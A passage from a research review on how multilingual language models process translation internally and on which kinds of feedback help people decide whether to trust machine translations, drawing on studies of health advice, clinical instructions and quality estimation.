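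The sharing was clearest for content words. The models used shared middle-layer features in all five languages to complete "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four". They relied mostly on features specific to English or French to predict the preposition after "It was a piece" or *J'ai bu une tasse* ("I drank a cup"). Words like *of* express much of a sentence's grammar, so these results do not suggest a universal grammar in the middle layers. But some grammatical features do span languages, such as the plural-verb feature that Solinsky and Pakhomov found in Pythia.

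In the last layers, a few features were active on at least half of all tokens in their language. Switching off one language's features and adding another's made the corresponding word in the second language much more likely, though making it the top prediction usually took further adjustments. The languages that dominated training had fewer such features. This agrees with the finding that Gemma's language heads are hardly necessary for writing English.

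### Failures in Arabic and their repair

Harrasse and colleagues studied why models still do worse in some languages if languages share features in the middle layers. They used prompts such as "The opposite of 'men' is", which should lead to "women". The model trained on 90% English failed in Arabic. Its attribution graph lacked a group of features related to men and women that appeared in most of the other languages, and features that copy *men* from the prompt seem to have prevailed. When the researchers added the missing group, the model answered correctly. Even the model trained on equal amounts of each language could not complete the Arabic version of "Football, cycling, baseball are all" until they strengthened its features for sports.

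They trace part of the problem to tokenisation. Although the tokeniser was trained on equal amounts of all five languages, it used 1.97 tokens per Arabic word and 1.53 per English word, and its splits rarely matched Arabic morphemes. For instance, it split *tafaqad* ("inspect") into *taf* and *qad*, neither of which means anything. The early layers then had to reassemble words, and fragmented words had weaker connections to the features that produce the answer.

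These repairs support the diagnosis, but in this form they could not be used to correct unknown errors. The researchers already knew the right answers, grouped the features by hand and tried many strengths, up to a factor of 30, to find those that worked best. The transcoders also only approximate the models. The models had to find an opposite or a category in Arabic but did not have to translate anything, so the study does not show that the method would correct a mistranslation.

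### Whether models work in English internally

The idea that models translate everything into English internally comes largely from a method called the logit lens. It applies the model's final step, which turns a hidden state into word predictions, to a hidden state from a middle layer to see which words it favours. *LinguaMap* (2026) traces the idea to a 2024 study by Wendler and colleagues, which found that Llama 2 often passes through English in its middle layers even when the input and output are in other languages. Studies in 2025 by Schut and colleagues and by Lindsey and colleagues reached similar conclusions. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) adds that models later adapted to a new language kept predicting in their original one until the final layers. On this evidence, a model translating from French to Chinese would in effect go through English.

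The logit lens can show English at a middle layer even if the hidden state there contains nothing specific to English. Suppose the final step represents *flower* as (1, 0) and French *fleur* as (0.8, 0.6), where the second coordinate marks French. If a middle layer holds only the concept, as (1, 0), its dot product is 1 with *flower* and 0.8 with *fleur*, so the lens shows English. When a later layer adds the French mark to give (1, 1), the dot products become 1 and 1.4, and the lens shows French. English would then be the default, as the singular may be for nouns.

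Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested how far the answer depends on the method by comparing the logit lens with two alternatives on the same hidden states. The tuned lens first applies a learned correction to make a middle layer's states more like those of the last layer. The other alternative identifies which language's typical hidden states a given state most resembles, without using words.

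For ordinary multilingual text, the logit lens gave by far the most weight to English, while the other two favoured the languages in the task. The results differed most for moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1. None of the three methods is neutral. The tuned lens, for example, learns to predict the final hidden state, so it may reveal the output language at too early a layer.

How much English appears in the hidden layers also depends on the model. In translations between two languages other than English, Llama-2-7B gave fairly high probability to English words in many layers. Aya-23-8B, which is more multilingual, did this less, and Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three, did it least. Together with the shared features in the model trained without English, this suggests that an English stage results from training mostly on English data and is not required for translation.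 The middle layers of newer models are better described as largely shared between languages, with a bias towards English that current methods cannot measure reliably.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) also supports a shared process. On math problems, the correct answer emerged through the layers in a similar way across languages, although this study too relied on the logit lens.

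### Heads that help with grammar

The parts described so far correspond to tasks, languages or concepts, not to grammatical categories. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) come closer to grammar in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, which studies choices that depend on surrounding sentences and involve gender, formality, auxiliary verbs or inflection. To translate "The lamp is new. It is bright" into German, for example, a model has to render *it* as *sie*, because *Lampe* ("lamp") is feminine.

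The researchers tested whether a model gives the highest probability to the right translation among several that differ in one word, such as *sie*, *er* and *es*. They forced one attention head at a time to place 99% of its attention on the helpful word, here the lamp, and checked whether accuracy improved. A model has thousands of combinations of heads and relations, so they used its gradients to choose the most promising ones first, which cut the computation by more than 96%.

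They tested 50 such phenomena in four models and four language directions, and found heads that improved accuracy when made to attend to the relevant word. Some of these heads helped with several kinds of relation, so a head that helps with gender may also help with other relations. How strongly a head normally attended to the relevant word did not reliably indicate how much the head affected accuracy. The researchers suggest that several heads can do the same job. As with other interventions, forcing a head to attend to a word may not reveal what the head does in normal use. Even so, these experiments connect parts of a translating model to specific grammatical choices.

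### What the interventions can repair

Most of these interventions start translation or set its language. This is useful because writing in the wrong language is one of the most common translation failures of language models. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) proposes a related method for multilingual models in general. The method adds features of the desired language to the hidden states while the model runs, without further training.

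But a clear instruction can usually achieve the same effect as steering. Steering did much better than instructions only in the smallest Gemma model, which has 270 million weights and follows instructions poorly. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that better labels for sparse autoencoder features made steering considerably more effective, but still less effective than prompting on a standard benchmark. Correcting a lost negation or a wrong noun would require finding the part of the model that caused that error, which the work on heads and initiation features did not attempt. The pronoun experiments come closest, since they changed which of several words the model preferred.

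The general findings carry over from one model to another better than the individual parts do. Lasnier and colleagues found language heads and translation heads in all three model families, but had to search for them separately in each model. The initiation features from Gemma did not transfer to Llama.

Even within one model, different searches can find different heads. In Llama-2-7B, Lasnier and colleagues found that four of the five most important heads from an earlier study of word translation were language heads, but that study's most important head had almost no effect in their test. In a Qwen model, their search missed the heads that another group had linked to matching each translated word with its source, perhaps because neither faulty prompt was designed to reveal that function. To find the heads that cause a particular kind of error, an engineer would therefore need pairs of prompts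 that differ only in that respect.

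## What helps people decide whether to trust a translation

Most people see only a translation system's output, and they often can't read one of the two languages. The claim that opaque hidden states leave users with weak grounds for trust is about these people. Researchers can test parts of it by showing them good and bad translations and recording which ones they accept.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

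Trust is an attitude, such as the belief that a system translates accurately, while reliance is an act, such as sending the translation to someone. A traveller who doubts a translation may still act on it because there is no alternative. Reliance is appropriate when people use the translations that are good enough for their purpose and reject the others.

Suppose someone has to decide about 100 translated notices, of which 90 are good and 10 contain a serious error.

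| | Uses the translation | Rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Good translation | 80 (appropriate) | 10 (under-reliance) |
| Bad translation | 4 (over-reliance) | 6 (appropriate) |

This person makes the right decision 86 times. Someone who used all 100 notices would be right 90 times, but would pass along every serious error. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of safety when errors are rare. People who trust translations more usually make fewer mistakes in the first row of the table and more in the second, so more trust is not in itself an improvement.

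### Sharing health advice in Spanish

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish to imagine passing on COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. The analysis covers 72 people, who each judged 20 translations. Five bilingual annotators had rated the translations, and their majority vote was that half were safe to share and half needed review. Nearly all of those needing review contained a critical error that researchers had planted, such as an altered fact or an omission.

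Participants first decided without help, then decided again with one of four kinds of feedback:

- Error highlights coloured suspicious Spanish words by severity. They came from xCOMET, a separate model trained to find translation errors.
- A written explanation by the language model Llama 3 assessed the translation in a few sentences.
- A back-translation by Google Translate turned the Spanish into English again.
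- A question table listed questions about the English text, with one set of answers from the original and another from the back-translation. Matching answers were orange, and the others were blue.

| Feedback | Right decisions before | Right decisions after | Bad translations accepted | Good translations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all groups) | 62.2% | – | 49.1% | 26.7% |
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 45.4% | 24.7% |
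| Written explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 31.9% | 29.1% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 37.8% | 19.5% |
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 31.3% | 15.2% |

Every kind of feedback except highlights improved accuracy significantly. The question table raised accuracy by 10.6 percentage points and back-translation by 11.3, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer one over the other. Ki and colleagues consider the question table the most effective, but the people who received it were already the most accurate group without help.

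The written explanations seem to have made people more cautious about good and bad translations alike. They reduced how often people accepted bad translations about as much as the question table did, but people also rejected slightly more good translations than they had without feedback. The explanations led people to change a right decision to a wrong one in 13.3% of cases, compared with 7% to 8% for back-translation and the question table.

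The researchers also scored whether people were confident in the right places. If $c_e$ is the confidence in decision $e$, from 1 to 5, and $s_e$ is 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, the confidence-weighted accuracy over $n$ decisions is

$$\mathrm{CWA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{e} s_e\,\frac{c_e}{5}$$

Someone who makes three right decisions and one wrong one, all with full confidence, scores 0.5. If they had the lowest confidence in the wrong decision, they would score 0.7. The average score rose from 0.28 to 0.49 with the question table, from 0.19 to 0.39 with back-translation, and only from 0.16 to 0.24 with highlights.

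Highlights probably failed because they marked words that the participants could not read. One participant complained that the highlights did not show what the marked words meant. Participants who received highlights also reported the most mental effort and gave them the lowest helpfulness ratings.

### Physicians and discharge instructions

In a hospital, accepting one wrong translation can matter more than needlessly rejecting many good ones. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians read 28 sentences from real emergency-department instructions and decided whether to give patients Google's Chinese translations. Three bilingual physicians had rated each translation for accuracy and clinical risk.

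All participants first decided without help. Then 35 saw a back-translation, and 30 saw a label derived from the quality model COMET-QE. The label described the translation as consistent with the source, as keeping most of its meaning, or as keeping only some of it.

The quality labels raised confidence-weighted accuracy from 11.2 to 19.6, apparently out of 100, while back-translation left it almost unchanged (7.9 and 8.6). But back-translation was far better than the labels at exposing dangerous errors.

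| Content of the sentence | Clinical risk of the translation | Right decisions with back-translation | Right decisions with quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and medication | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Advice to drink fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Advice to avoid certain painkillers | Mild | 31% | 23% |

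The labels explain much of this. Of the nine translations with at least moderate risk, COMET-QE rated two as consistent and five as retaining most of the meaning, including both high-risk translations. A physician who sees the second label has no way to tell whether the lost part is dangerous. Confidence-weighted accuracy hides this problem because it counts every sentence equally, and the labels did help physicians recognise the translations that were fine.

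Back-translation is also imperfect, because the second translation can undo an error or add a new one. This may be why so few physicians noticed the problem in the advice about painkillers. Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of feedback, which seems sensible, but they did not test the combination.

### Readers who cannot check the source

Unlike the sender, the neighbour and the patient can read the translation but not the original, so a back-translation is no use to them. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied such readers at a language museum in Washington. The 452 visitors in the analysis helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find a lost item. They read four short messages in Spanish with English translations, and for each one chose which of two pictures showed the place she described.

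The first and last translations were correct. The two in the middle had errors, whose type depended on the group:

- An obvious language error that did not affect the choice of picture, such as "I touched the white speakers hanging from the aol".
- A fluent translation with the wrong meaning that did not affect the choice.
- A fluent translation with the wrong meaning that pointed to the wrong picture. For example, *Había varias pantallas chicas* ("There were several small screens") became "There were several girls in glasses", and the wrong picture showed a girl in glasses.

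In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of choosing the right picture were about a ninth as high with a misleading translation as with a correct one. Visitors with good Spanish were not misled, but those with some or none were. Confidence did not vary measurably with the type of error. Visitors with no Spanish did not rate even the visibly broken English as worse than correct translations. However, only 63 visitors had no Spanish, and they were divided among three groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

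After each choice, visitors learned whether they had been right. At the end, willingness to use the system again averaged 2.81 out of 5 after language errors, 2.90 after misleading translations and 3.00 after harmless changes of meaning. These differences were all small. The first two averages were significantly lower than the third but did not differ significantly from each other.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who don't know the source language rely too much on translations because they don't know how else to decide, not because they are sure the translations are correct. This is plausible, but everyone had to pick a picture, and nobody could reject the translation or ask a Spanish speaker. The experiment therefore measured whether people could detect an error more than whether they would choose to rely on the translation.

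### Translations that read well but lose content

Even people who can read both texts may miss what a fluent version leaves out. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, showed 306 people, nearly all native English speakers, texts that a system had supposedly translated into Chinese and back. The researchers had actually prepared the English results in advance. ChatGPT wrote a readable version, and a researcher then restored some of the lost content to make a more faithful one. The sources were simple stories or passages from the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius.

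| Source | Version | Shared content words | Quality (1 to 7) | Trust (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple story | Readable | 38% | 5.27 | 6.70 |
| Simple story | Faithful | 71% | 5.85 | 7.43 |
| *Meditations* | Readable | 14% | 5.21 | 6.73 |
| *Meditations* | Faithful | 45% | 5.23 | 6.57 |

For the stories, people rated the faithful version higher by 0.57 standard deviations for quality and 0.40 for trust. For the *Meditations*, the difference in quality was 0.01, and trust did not differ reliably. People gave a good rating (5 on this scale means "good") to a version that shared only 14% of the content words. Word overlap exaggerates the loss because it counts synonyms as missing, but the faithful version also scored higher on two automatic measures of meaning and quality.

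Mao and colleagues used only two texts of each kind, and the difficult texts also differed from the stories in style and subject. They collected ratings for the readable and faithful versions in different periods between 2023 and 2025, when people were getting used to chatbots. They also measured trust as an attitude, so we don't know who would have acted on the translations. Still, the results suggest that showing the source on the screen is not enough when the source is hard to follow.

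### Marking the words behind a low score

A sentence-level score, such as the one behind the physicians' labels, does not show where the error is. Explainable quality estimation is meant to also mark the words responsible for a low score. *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition on this problem for four language pairs. Six teams built systems that scored translations and ranked the words by how much they reduced the score. Human annotators had marked the errors that justified their own scores.

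In one example, the Romanian source meant that Serbian troops began pursuing the retreating Austrians, but the translation was "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal". All three annotators marked "withdrawal", and two marked "Austria". One team's system gave these two words its highest values.

That team ranked words by the attention weights inside its quality model, multiplied by the lengths of the vectors they apply to. The multiplication is a reasonable correction because attention weights alone can mislead. For Romanian to English, the highest-ranked words included 68% of the marked errors, compared with 42% for LIME, a standard method that fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complex one, and 19% for random ranking. The overall winner, which had also learned from artificial word labels, reached 78%. For German to Chinese, the team reached only 37% and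 the winner only 57%.

The attention weights came from the model that scored the translation, so they could show why a word lowered the score but not why the translation model produced it. The competition also measured how well the marks agreed with human annotations, which tests whether the marks are plausible, not whether they changed anyone's decision.

Current systems mostly learn to predict the errors directly. *TTLab at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) contrasts xCOMET, which both scores a sentence and detects errors, with GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to mark errors by type. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model that writes out each error with its severity and category. The model also quotes the surrounding words so that a user can tell which occurrence of a repeated word is wrong, and it performed competitively with xCOMET.

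*Rubric-as-Experts* (2026) first filters out translations that seem correct, then decides how many types of error to check for in each remaining one. Its reasoning is that a short list of error types misses errors, while a long one produces false alarms. In *North Small Translate*, Cohere researchers found that training on human annotations alone barely improved error detection, perhaps because annotators are inconsistent, so they used annotations from a strong language model instead.

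All these systems need only the source and the translation. They have hidden states of their own, but they do not read the translator's.

| Feedback | Information it uses | Uses the translator's internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation and question table | Source and translation | No |
| Explanation by a language model | Source and translation | No |
| xCOMET, GemSpanEval, GEMBA-MQM | Source and translation | No |
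| Attention-based marks in Eval4NLP | Internal states of the quality model | No |
| Uncertainty highlights | Output probabilities over repeated runs of the translator | Only indirectly |
| Predictions read from middle layers | Hidden states of the translator | Yes |

### Highlights from the translator's own signals

Estimating a translation's quality from the internal workings of the system that produced it is an old idea, but for years researchers hardly explored it for neural systems. *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) found that the only earlier work of this kind used the spread of attention weights in recurrent networks.

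Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, compared ten signals for detecting wrong words in a translation. For translations from English into six languages, the best signal was how much a word's log-probability varied when they ran the translator ten times with random parts switched off. Its average precision, which measures how well a ranking puts wrong words ahead of right ones, was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for random ranking. Applying the logit lens to the translator's middle layers gave at most 0.43, no better than the ordinary output probability. The spread of attention gave at most 0.37.

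In its usual form, the larger version of xCOMET also scored 0.43, and it scored 0.56 when the researchers used its confidence values. The usual form was fairly precise but found few errors. For English to Italian, the two versions caught only 26% and 32% of the wrong tokens. When xCOMET found no errors, Ki and colleagues' participants saw the message "AI did not detect any errors". Because xCOMET misses so many errors, this message could easily reassure someone about a bad translation.

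The closest thing to a direct test of how internal signals affect users is *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), which recruited 42 professional translators. In the main task, 24 of them corrected translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some worked without highlights, while others saw highlights based on xCOMET, the translation model's uncertainty over repeated runs, or other professionals' edits.

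The researchers had planted 13 critical errors, such as a negated statement or a changed number. Translators who saw highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors than those who did not. Only the uncertainty highlights covered every planted error in both languages. But most translators believed the highlights had not influenced them or helped them find errors, and several found them distracting. Even the highlights based on human edits got little praise, so users' opinions of an aid may be a poor guide to its effect.

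These results favour internal signals, but there were only three translators for each kind of highlight in each language, so differences between individuals could have affected the comparison. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the uncertainty method to detect, because the translation system had not generated them, whereas it assigns a high probability to the mistakes it makes itself.

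The translators could also read both languages, and a highlight based on uncertainty does not explain the choice of word. No published experiment appears to have tested whether explanations drawn from a translation model's hidden states help people who cannot read one of the languages accept good translations and reject bad ones. Nor has anyone shown that describing those states in grammatical terms would help.

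### Whether opacity causes distrust

The Eval4NLP organisers introduced their competition by claiming that black-box models undermine users' trust. None of the translation studies tested this by giving some people an opaque system and others a transparent one, but their results suggest that distrust is not the main problem. People who do not know the relevant language seem more likely to accept too much than too little, although they also reject many good translations. Without feedback, Ki and colleagues' participants accepted about half of the bad translations and rejected about a quarter of the good ones. Museum visitors were no less confident when a translation misled them, and readers of Marcus Aurelius gave good ratings to a version that had lost much of the text.

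Opacity could still be harmful, because it may leave people without reasons to doubt a fluent but wrong translation. But research in other fields suggests that explanations may not always supply those reasons. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. When the system was wrong, they did best in the conditions they trusted least. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reviews mixed results and reports that explanations help more when they show where a system might fail than when they describe its reasoning in general.

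Uncertainty scores do not solve the problem either. In a small test reported in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts who saw such scores still agreed with wrong classifications of blood cells in 12 of 30 responses. The system had reported low uncertainty for half of the 30 responses, so some of the errors came from the scores rather than the experts.

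The question table and back-translation fit this pattern because both give people something specific to compare. People also rated the question table highest for trust, so useful feedback can be popular.

### Tested reliability and rare errors

Arguably, users need only evidence of how often a system is wrong on texts like theirs, not explanations or access to hidden states. A hospital can get this evidence without examining the network's internals. Mehandru and colleagues cite an earlier assessment of Google's translations of discharge instructions, which found potentially harmful errors in 2% of Spanish sentences and 8% of Chinese ones. These figures are much more useful for deciding where to use the system than a general statement that it is a black box.

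Tests can miss rare errors. Suppose a dangerous error occurs in one sentence out of 1,000. A test of 300 sentences has about a 74% chance of containing no example of it, but a hospital that translated 100,000 sentences a year would produce about 100 such errors. Even a perfect result on 300 sentences would only show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Physicians also cannot use an average error rate to identify which sentences are wrong.

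Tested reliability therefore matters more when people decide whether to use a system at all. For individual decisions, they also need warnings about particular sentences. These warnings do not have to come from hidden states. Back-translation revealed the knee error to 91% of the physicians who saw it, without any information from inside the network. The case for internal signals is stronger where outside models perform poorly, as they do in some languages with little training data. To establish that case, researchers would have to give people the same translations, with a realistic rate of errors and either internal or external warnings, and count how many bad translations they still accept.
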